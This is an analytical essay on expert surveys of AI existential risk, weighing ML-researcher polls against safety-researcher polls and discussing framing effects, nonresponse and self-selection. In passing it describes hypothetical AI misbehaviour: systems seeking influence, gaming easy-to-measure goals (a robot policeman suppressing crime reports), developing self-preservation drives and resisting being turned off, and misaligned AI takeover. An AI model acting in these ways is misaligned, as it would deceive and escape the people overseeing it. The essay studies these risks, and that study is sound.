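# Should AI risk surveys poll safety researchers or machine learning researchers?

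## Surveys of machine learning researchers and the objection to them

Claims about how dangerous advanced AI is likely to be often rely on surveys of experts. The best-known surveys ask people who publish at machine learning conferences to estimate the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Critics object that these people know how to build AI systems but have not studied the risks, and that the surveys should poll safety researchers instead. Others reply that safety researchers entered their field because they were already worried about AI, so a poll of them would suffer from self-selection. Anyone who writes that "experts put the risk at 5%" takes a position in this dispute, usually without mentioning it, because the claim depends on the respondents being experts on the risk.

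An ML researcher is someone who publishes machine learning research on any topic. The large surveys invite those who have published at a leading conference or in a leading journal. Safety researchers work to understand or reduce risks from advanced AI, through technical research or through governance and strategy. The groups overlap because technical safety researchers publish at the same conferences and are invited to the same surveys. Governance specialists who write policy reports usually aren't invited, even if they know a lot about AI risk.

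### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time under Katja Grace. The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the top machine learning conferences. In 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the previous year's authors because another survey team had the other half, and 738 people (17% of those invited) responded.

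For 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed account by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues from October 2025, reports that they collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. About 1,600 messages bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 responded, a response rate of 15%. Authors from the two original conferences answered much like the full sample, so adding the other venues probably did not change the results.

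All respondents received a general question about the long run. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will eventually exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% probability among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

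Respondents also received, at random, one of three more direct questions. Each asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause and the time limit, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the earlier preprint, set out:

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean |
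|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. At least half of those who saw the first version answered 5% or less, while 47% answered 10% or more.

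Respondents gave higher estimates for extinction from losing control of AI systems (the second row) than for extinction from AI advances of any kind, even though the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more probable. Each person saw only one version, so the inconsistency is between groups. It is probably a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording or layout of a question. The same thing happened in 2022, when the medians for the first two versions were also 5% and 10%, with about 150 people answering each.

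The questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, but headlines tend to mention only extinction. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a long reply to critics, concedes that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence it is a small part.

These figures date from October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, but they appear to be the latest available. In her October 2025 reply, Grace described the results of the 2024 edition as "coming soon". The AI Impacts blog listed no such results in January 2026, and her page still had the same wording that June.

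### Does building AI make someone an expert on its risks?

Anyone estimating the chance of extinction from AI has to judge whether future systems will pursue goals of their own, whether their makers could detect and correct bad goals, and how companies and governments will behave. Years of work on image recognition give little practice in any of this. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, argued in 2021 that AI researchers specialize in sub-branches such as computer vision, which does not make them experts in safety. He added that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert."

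The comparison is a good one because making a system work and finding how it fails are different skills. Polling the programmers who wrote a bank's software would be a poor way to estimate how often attackers will break into it. But the comparison also helps the other side, because break-ins are frequent enough that security experts find out when they are wrong. Safety researchers who estimate the probability of existential catastrophe get no such correction, since none has happened.

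*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes Yampolskiy's remark and provides some evidence for the objection. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses, about a tenth of them from safety researchers. Participants rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of capable systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, or had heard only the name. The share was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem. The abstract says 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well.

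This proves less than it first seems to. In the same sample, 43% were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning, so ignorance of specialist terms is not limited to safety. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name, and 51% agreed that drives to self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Field found that participants who knew the term were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation is weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation), and it would also appear if people who were already worried were more likely to read the safety literature. The data support the modest claim that many ML researchers answer questions about existential risk without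 knowing the main arguments in any detail.

Grace and colleagues concede much of this objection. They call their respondents "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and add that these researchers may lack knowledge of the non-technical factors that influence AI's course. They also treat the framing effects as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. In 2023, for example, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years or within 34, depending on whether the question fixed the probability or the date.

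The team defends the survey more confidently as a measure of opinion. Even uncertain guesses are enough to disprove what Grace describes as a common assumption, that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured.

The expertise objection has no force when the purpose is to learn what ML researchers think, because that requires asking them. But the team wants somewhat more from the survey. The same paper says AI researchers are "among the best-positioned to make informative educated guesses" about AI's future, and the headlines of January 2024 presented the 5% as news about the danger rather than about the profession. Using the figure as an estimate of the danger requires an argument that these respondents are good at estimating it, and the survey contains no such argument.

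### The people who did not answer

Even as a measure of opinion, the survey could be inaccurate, because about 85% of the people with working addresses never responded. If they worry less than those who did, the published medians are too high, an example of non-response bias.

The survey team tried to prevent nonresponse bias. Its invitations described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. The team sent each person an advance notice and several reminders. In a pilot, the group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate than the group that wasn't, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry, women and highly cited authors were under-represented among respondents, but most of these traits had no significant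 connection with views on the outcome of advanced AI.

Grace also argues that if unconcerned people disliked questions about extinction, many would have left on reaching them, yet 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried, the true median would be at the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. If the least worried 5% of the rest also skipped the extinction question, the true median would be at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%. The argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished.

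She accepts that safety researchers are probably more eager than others to take part. Respondents thanked by name in the preprint include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so safety researchers probably made up no more than roughly that share. The median is the same 5% among people who had barely thought about those impacts.

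This rules out the idea that the headline figure came from a large group of people committed to worrying about AI, but people who opened the survey and left could still have affected it somewhat. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share of people at 5% or more on the general question would drop from 58% to about 49%, and the median would fall to just under 5%. Even this assumption, the most extreme possible, has a small effect. The much larger number who never opened the survey could shift the result further, but to decline because of its contents, they would have had to guess them from a vague email, the names on it, or the links to earlier editions.

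### Complaints about the questions

At least one researcher is known to have read the survey questions and refused to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined because many of the questions came from an "existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and nobody asked them to back up their predictions.

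Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He thinks the survey "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and that such vagueness distracts from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she does most requests from strangers. She objected to the sampling frame, which leaves out the main AI ethics conferences.

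Grace answered in Scientific American that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out, though not to the exclusion of everything else. The article also raised the issue of AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Grace later replied that funds for such work have been easy to find, so she has little incentive to please anyone, and that much of the money raised for the survey was paid to respondents to reduce bias.

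Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies only to the general question. The three direct questions don't contain it, and their medians are no lower. Van Erven's objection is stronger, because two of these three questions specify no mechanism, and the one that does, loss of control, got the highest estimates. Respondents may have been picturing quite different disasters, or none in particular.

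### What researchers say without a prompt

A team at University College London avoided the problem by asking an open question. In June and July 2024 it invited 99,516 randomly chosen researchers with AI papers on the preprint server arXiv to take a survey, offering no payment. The survey included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%), while existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

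The team drew large conclusions from that last figure. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "Our survey suggests not", and O'Donovan and colleagues present the result as a corrective to the field of AI safety. They also fault ESPAI for treating its respondents as people with privileged access to the future, a criticism that Yampolskiy, surprisingly, shares. Grace in turn points to the team's response rate. The team reports 7.6%, which counts every survey started, but the 4,260 responses it analysed are about 4% of the invitations.

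The 3% covers only one of three related categories. The others are "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). ESPAI's direct questions cover much of this ground under a single heading. Together the three categories come to at most 8.4% (an answer could fall under several), not far behind the most common worry.

More importantly, the two surveys measure different things. The 3.4% is a share of people, while ESPAI's 5% is a probability. A researcher might see a 10% chance that AI will one day destroy humanity and be nearly certain that it will fill the next election with fakes. She would answer 10% on ESPAI, but if asked for the one thing that worries her most, she may well write "fake news", which the London team would count as misinformation. ESPAI's results show the same pattern, with the spread of false information ranking first among eleven worrying scenarios and 86% of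 respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London team's first report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), also found that researchers think it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

An open question records only what comes to mind first, while a closed question draws a number even from people who had no view until they read it. ESPAI respondents who had never considered extinction from AI were still asked for a probability, and 5% is a natural way to write "unlikely, but who knows". There is some evidence that such numbers change easily. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the odds of death by lightning. Grace replies that only one study has found the effect, and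 that a person who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would type 0 or 1, not 5. The second point seems right for people who hold such a belief, but it applies less to people who had no view.

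## Surveys of safety researchers

Safety researchers have usually thought about existential catastrophe before being surveyed, which should make their answers less arbitrary than those of people who first meet the question in a survey. But they are harder to sample. Anyone can compile a list of NeurIPS authors, but there is no equivalent list of people who work on AI risk, so surveyors have to pick some organisations, or an event, and write to the people there. Three such surveys since 2020 have produced median estimates between 10% and 30%, and a good part of that spread seems to come from differences in survey design.

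### Bensinger's survey of May 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. MIRI is a nonprofit whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is among the most pessimistic people in the field. Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts shared the survey at OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the funder Open Philanthropy. He got 44 replies, or about 38%.

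Both questions asked how likely it is that the future will be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. The research question gave the cause as humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and the misalignment question gave it as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 20% for the research question and 30% for the misalignment question, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers to each ranged from 2% to 98%.

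In an online argument shortly before the survey, Bensinger repeated his 2017 forecast that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give a probability above 10% to a claim very similar to the one in the research question. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58%) did. He reported that his forecast had been wrong, suggested that the field had probably shifted since 2017, and admitted that he should have hedged more.

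Bensinger's forecast would have come true if it had been "10% or more" instead of above 10%. Five of the eight people who fell short answered exactly 10%, so 16 of the 19 answered 10% or more. But five of the 11 people who answered above 10% came from MIRI, Bensinger's own employer, and only six of the other 14 gave an answer that high. He may have been generalising from his colleagues.

Respondents' comments suggest that these numbers were not the product of long study, and that some respondents had no stable probability even though they knew the arguments. One reported spending about three minutes on the question. Another, who gave 68% and 63%, wrote that "changing my mood could easily move me tens of %age points." A third answered the misalignment question with a range from 10% to 90%.

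Safety researchers' answers also differ by speciality. The 26 people who described themselves only as technical safety researchers had a median of 35% on the misalignment question, against about 17% for the ten who described themselves only as governance or strategy researchers. Leaving out MIRI lowers the technical median to 30%. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a survey that reached only technical researchers might well produce different results from one that reached only governance researchers.

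### Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey of scenarios

A larger survey had already gone out in August 2020, although its results appeared only in June 2021, less than two weeks after Bensinger's. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported 75 replies from 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, a response rate of 56%. They wanted to know what kind of catastrophe these people had in mind. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how probable it was that each of five scenarios had happened:

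- "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's book of that name: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Influence-seeking: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and once the systems are capable enough, humans die out or permanently lose all control.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue what is simple to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
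- War between humans, made worse by developments in AI.
- Deliberate misuse of AI.

The survey also included an option for other scenarios. The influence-seeking and easy-to-measure scenarios come from an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a commentary on the survey, illustrates the problem of easy-to-measure goals with a robot policeman told to reduce the crime rate, which it does by making crimes hard to report.

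Most of the safety researchers surveyed did not consider the five scenarios equally likely, although the medians were almost the same, between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other". Of the respondents, 64% gave 10% or less to at least three of the options, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The medians were similar because these disagreements cancelled out. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option, so they were roughly a third to two thirds of the way to complete polarisation.

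The respondents were also unsure of their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). Confidence was this low even though the surveyors had selected people who had formed their own views, and had told them to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour.

Among respondents, 69% said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Astral Codex Ten calls this the "classic" scenario that started the field. The change is some evidence against the idea that safety researchers only ever confirm what they believed on arrival. But these respondents had not necessarily become less worried, or come to find the reasoning behind the scenario less plausible. As Clarke and colleagues point out, they may have come to think that some other catastrophe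 would happen first.

The published report left out how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was in the first place. Clarke supplied those figures in a comment on Bensinger's results:

| Probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 10% | 23% |
| Within the next 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| At any time, if longtermists, effective altruists and rationalists did no further work on AI safety and governance | 25% | 32% |

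The last row is for a world without the movements that much of the field belongs to. Taken at face value, the medians imply that safety researchers expect work by people like themselves to remove more than half of the risk, which is a generous estimate of their own usefulness. The 10% is therefore an estimate of the risk that remains after a good deal of successful safety work, and it would be higher for a reader who expects less of that work.

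The question behind the 10% covered war and misuse as well as extinction from unaligned AI. It also counted futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. Astral Codex Ten took the figure more narrowly, as the probability that unaligned AI will cause human extinction. A reader objected that the definition even seemed to include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented, and the surveyors replied that they had intended this and should have made it clearer. The median respondent gave the three scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals a combined 50% of the risk, so as a very rough guess, about half of the 10% concerns the danger that people usually associate with AI safety.

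### Why the two 2021 results differ

Clarke's question produced lower estimates than Bensinger's misalignment question, although it should have produced higher ones because it also covered misuse and war. The median was 10% in Clarke's survey and 30% in Bensinger's, and the means were 23% and about 40%. The two surveys took place less than a year apart and drew on overlapping groups of people.

Clarke and Bensinger both noticed an obvious possible explanation, the share of respondents who worked at MIRI. In Bensinger's survey, five of the 27 people who stated an affiliation worked there (19%), compared with one of 43 in Clarke's (2%). MIRI's staff are far more pessimistic than everyone else, so their share could matter a lot in samples this small.

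Bensinger's figures for the misalignment question make it possible to check. The five MIRI respondents averaged 0.80. The 17 people who gave no affiliation include the one who answered with a range, and the other 16 averaged 0.446. The remaining 22 respondents, from other named organisations, averaged 0.278. The overall mean is therefore

(5 × 0.80 + 16 × 0.446 + 22 × 0.278) / 43 ≈ 0.40

and without MIRI it is

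(16 × 0.446 + 22 × 0.278) / 38 ≈ 0.35.

The five MIRI respondents, out of 43, raise the mean by about five percentage points. That is a large effect for one organisation, but removing them closes less than a third of the gap between the mean and Clarke's 23%. The median is 30% with or without them. Some of the respondents who gave no affiliation may also have worked at MIRI, but also removing the three of them with the highest answers would leave the median at 30% and lower the mean to about 30%.

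The other differences in who received the surveys don't obviously explain why Clarke's result was lower. Clarke's team left out OpenAI and DeepMind and added smaller or less specialised groups, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Partnership on AI and the Montreal institute Mila. But OpenAI's staff were among the less worried people in Bensinger's survey, with a mean of about 21%, so leaving them out should have raised Clarke's result. Perhaps the groups that Clarke's team added were even less worried. Bensinger guessed that these groups included more people who mainly studied something other than advanced AI.

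Bensinger's phrase, "drastically less than it could have been", sounds milder than Clarke's "existential catastrophe", though they meant much the same thing. Bensinger explained afterwards that losing a tenth of all the galaxies humanity could ever reach would count. Few people would call a flourishing civilisation with nine tenths of the reachable universe a catastrophe. One of his respondents complained that the phrase could describe either that sort of future or the destruction of the world, and "split the difference". Clarke suspected that some of his respondents made the opposite mistake and read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, despite the definition.

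The answer formats also differed. Bensinger asked respondents to write in a number. Clarke's team had respondents choose from a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that having so many low options leads respondents to think low answers are normal. This seems plausible, although nobody has tested it on these questions.

Bensinger acknowledged that his own views could have led respondents to give higher answers. His pessimism was well known, and he had just been arguing about it on a forum that many of them read. Respondents can also feel pressure to give lower answers. One person who took Clarke's survey recalled feeling odd about answering 65% to questions on which he expected reputable colleagues to say 10%, though he believed the survey was anonymous and gave his real view.

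Too many things changed at once to say how much each contributed. Still, the comparison shows that the median estimate among safety researchers can be 10% or 30%, depending on choices that a headline would never mention. This threefold difference is larger than the twofold difference that ESPAI's change of wording produced among ML researchers. If these are framing effects, greater familiarity with the subject evidently does not protect people from them.

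The choice of organisations can still matter a great deal when a study is small or reports a mean. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on interviews with 17 safety experts about what their community believes, none of them from MIRI. Including two or three people from MIRI would have been enough to change how pessimistic the field appeared.

### The 2026 summit survey

The most recent figures come from attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, CEA's announcement of an earlier edition, describes it as an event for professionals who work on reducing existential risks, either directly or indirectly, for example by making grants. The attendees are therefore not all researchers, and not all specialise in AI.

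In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

The question does not mention AI, so nuclear war and engineered pandemics also count. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Others counted only futures in which human values no longer have any influence, so the 25% figure combines answers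 to several different questions.

The organisers presented the respondents as "leaders and key thinkers" in the field, which readers soon disputed. One critic from within the field wrote that the summit selects heavily for the views of a social cluster around effective altruism and its shared offices, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. He called the procedure an echo chamber, in which the organisers invite people partly because they agree with a set of ideas, give them memos by prominent members of the cluster, poll them, and announce that the leaders of the field agree.

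An organiser replied that this kind of selection was fair enough for an event about existential risk. He said that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably completed the survey before reading the memos, though he didn't have full data on this.

Another commenter thought the organiser had missed the point, because several groups care about existential risk without belonging to that cluster. He listed MIRI, Pause AI campaigners, academic machine learning, researchers who study interactions between many AI systems and societies, and Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were "decently" represented. The commenter also objected that few people in any of the groups are really thought leaders, and that averaging over everyone at a gathering of this size hides what those few believe. He suggested checking instead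 whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score.

The complaint about the memos applies most strongly to the survey's other results. Several widely read memos argued for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents then said that the field should spend more on it. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI. The complaint applies less to the estimate of overall risk, since people who work on existential risk are unlikely to revise that estimate much because of a reading list.

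The complaint about who was invited applies to the estimate, but the direction of the error isn't clear. More people from MIRI and Pause AI would probably have raised the median, and more academics would probably have lowered it. Inviting all the missing groups might have widened the spread but left the median about the same.

### The summit question beside the ESPAI question

The ESPAI question closest to the summit's is the version with a 100-year limit, for which ML researchers gave a median of 5%. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" caused by future AI advances. The summit's organisers named no cause, which can only raise the probability, and did not require disempowerment to be as severe as extinction, which should raise it further.

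The summit's time limit was also earlier than ESPAI's (2100 rather than 2123), which should make the summit's figure lower. The effect is probably small, because the median attendee gave even odds that by 2033 AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Someone who expects that will place most of the danger well before 2100.

The surveys also ran more than two years apart, in October 2023 and February 2026, and AI systems improved greatly in between. If ML researchers had answered in 2026, their median might have been higher too.

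Even so, the gap is wide. The two groups' answers overlap, since many ML researchers gave 10% or more. But the lowest answer at the summit was 5%, so at least half of the ML researchers were no more worried than the least worried of the 59 attendees. The differences in wording and date could explain some of this, but they would need to have very large effects to explain all of it. It is impossible to tell from these two surveys how much of the fivefold gap in medians reflects a real disagreement about AI.

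Using the same wording would help, but it would not be enough. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the ESPAI question that has no time limit for the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, far above that of the ML researchers and also above that of the summit's attendees. The paper attributes the difference from ESPAI partly to a small addition to the wording, the use of ranges instead of free numbers, and the passage of time, but also to the audience's self-selection. A self-selected group can therefore give higher estimates than experts without having expertise in AI risk.

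## Studies that compare the two groups

Safety researchers give higher estimates of the risk than ML researchers do, and there are two obvious explanations. Safety researchers may worry more because they have studied the risk more, which would make the ML researchers' 5% the less informed figure. Or people who were already worried may become safety researchers, in which case the higher figure mostly reflects who joined the field.

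### How self-selection alone can produce a gap

An invented example shows that the second explanation could be enough by itself. Suppose 1,000 young researchers hold different views on the risk before any of them picks a speciality, and the more worried ones are likelier to go into safety work:

| Estimate of the risk | Researchers | Share entering safety work | Entrants | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
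| 2% | 500 | 1% | 5 | 495 |
| 10% | 300 | 5% | 15 | 285 |
| 40% | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |

The mean estimate among all 1,000 is 12%. Among the 60 entrants it is

(5 × 2% + 15 × 10% + 40 × 40%) / 60 ≈ 29%,

while the other 940 average about 11%. The medians are even further apart, at 40% and 2%. A survey of the two groups would find a huge disagreement between specialists and non-specialists, although none of the specialists has learned anything yet.

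The example assumes that researchers disagreed about AI risk before there was a safety field to join, and they did. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, reported by the AI researcher Donald Michie in 1973. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half considered it negligible, most of the rest considered it substantial, and a few considered it overwhelming.

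Self-selection removes the reason for treating the gap itself as evidence, but it doesn't show that the entrants are wrong. If the true risk is 40%, self-selection has picked out the people who were already right.

Both explanations can be true of the same person. Someone might read the arguments, become worried because of them, and then become a safety researcher. She would have been worried before she joined the field, but because of something she had learned. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to follow people from before they first encountered the arguments, or randomly assign who studies them. In the survey by Clarke's team, 69% of safety researchers said they had lowered their probability for one scenario. This comes closest to the first design, but the respondents were relying on memory and had all already joined the field.

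### The comparison with philosophers of religion

The PhilPapers surveys have found that philosophers of religion are far more likely to be theists than other philosophers are. They also know the arguments about God's existence better than their colleagues do. Few atheists see this as a reason to convert, because religious people are more likely to take up the subject. Anyone who reasons this way about God but defers to safety researchers about AI should be able to explain how the cases differ.

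Many religious philosophers presumably had their faith from childhood, before they read any philosophy. Hardly anyone is brought up to fear AI, so safety researchers are more likely to have started worrying because of an argument. They may also have started because their friends did, which would be weaker evidence that the worry is justified. Another difference is that people can run experiments on AI systems, while philosophers of religion have nothing similar. The results don't settle how likely a catastrophe is, but they can count against particular claims about how AI systems behave.

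In one respect, the selection may be worse in AI safety than in the philosophy of religion. An atheist can have a good career attacking arguments for God, but a person who thinks the risk from AI is negligible has little reason to make a career of reducing it.

### Groups that differ in more than knowledge

Müller and Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They also estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level.

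| Group | Responses | Existential catastrophe (mean) | Far beyond humans within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 8% | 50% |

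Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between theoretical groups (the first two) and technical ones, though they also report that the vast majority of the second group, which gave the highest figure of all, did technical work. Members of that group stood out for thinking that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence, and for expecting machines to move well beyond human ability soon after reaching it. They also gave an extremely good outcome a higher probability than the most cited authors did (28% against 20%). So part of the gap looks like a disagreement about how powerful AI will become, rather than about how dangerous powerful AI would be.

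None of the four groups consisted of safety researchers, although seven people in the second had come only for a conference on the impacts and risks of general AI. The survey therefore can't show how studying safety affects people's estimates. Even among groups not made up of safety researchers, though, estimates from people who attend different AI conferences can differ threefold or more.

Self-selection by people worried about AI does not easily explain the philosophy conference's result. Its participants were often critical of bold claims about AI progress, so fear of superintelligence is unlikely to have drawn them there, yet their mean estimate was 18%. Who chose to answer may have affected this figure. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker, refused to respond to what he called "such a biased questionnaire". If other sceptics also refused, the 18% is too high. Müller and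 Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents from this group and the most cited authors, and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later, but three answers are very few, and the check covered only dates, not the risk of catastrophe.

Field did include safety researchers as a separate group. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with artificial general intelligence (AGI) defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The mean ratings included these:

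| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives to self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

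Safety researchers and academics differ most on the first statement and almost as much on the third. They nearly agree on the fourth, which sounds the most like science fiction. If these answers are typical, ML researchers are almost as ready as safety researchers to believe that an AI could come to resist control, but they are more confident that people could stop it and less convinced that the problem will arise soon.

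But there is little reason to assume that the answers are typical. Only about ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the research. All nine of the means he gives for safety researchers are whole numbers divided by seven (1.57 is 11/7, for instance), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. A gap of 1.7 points on a five-point scale is still too big to dismiss, but it is between academics and one small group of safety researchers.

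### Does familiarity go with worry?

If knowledge makes people worry, ML researchers who have thought more about the subject should give higher estimates than those who have thought less. They did so on the 2023 ESPAI's direct questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject, and 5% among those who had thought little or very little. They warn against reading much into such comparisons because, although thinking more about a topic presumably improves predictions, people may think about it a lot because they are concerned.

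The difference also disappears on the survey's general question about how advanced AI will turn out, where both groups gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. But in a second table in the same paper, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10%, against 34% of those who had thought little. The two tables can't both be right, because if 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must be above 10%. The tables also conflict on which group was more hopeful of an extremely good outcome. Both appear in the preprint and the journal version. The medians fit the rest of the survey better, since only 38% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome 10% or more, so the 71% isn't safe to quote until the conflict is explained.

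In the preprint, Grace and colleagues also use the 71% table to address the worry that respondents might have given far lower numbers if they had first seen examples of rare events, as the college graduates in Karger's study did. They think a drastic fall is unlikely because people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. The 9% median would support the same point without the doubtful table, but self-selection weakens the argument either way. People who were already worried would both think more about AI risk and give higher answers, whether or not thinking about it had made them better at judging small probabilities.

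Field's weak correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and taking catastrophic risks seriously has another problem besides self-selection. He calculated it for the whole sample, including safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and worry about the risks. Some of the correlation may therefore just reflect the difference between the two groups. The same problem affects his finding that 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation among ML researchers alone would be more useful.

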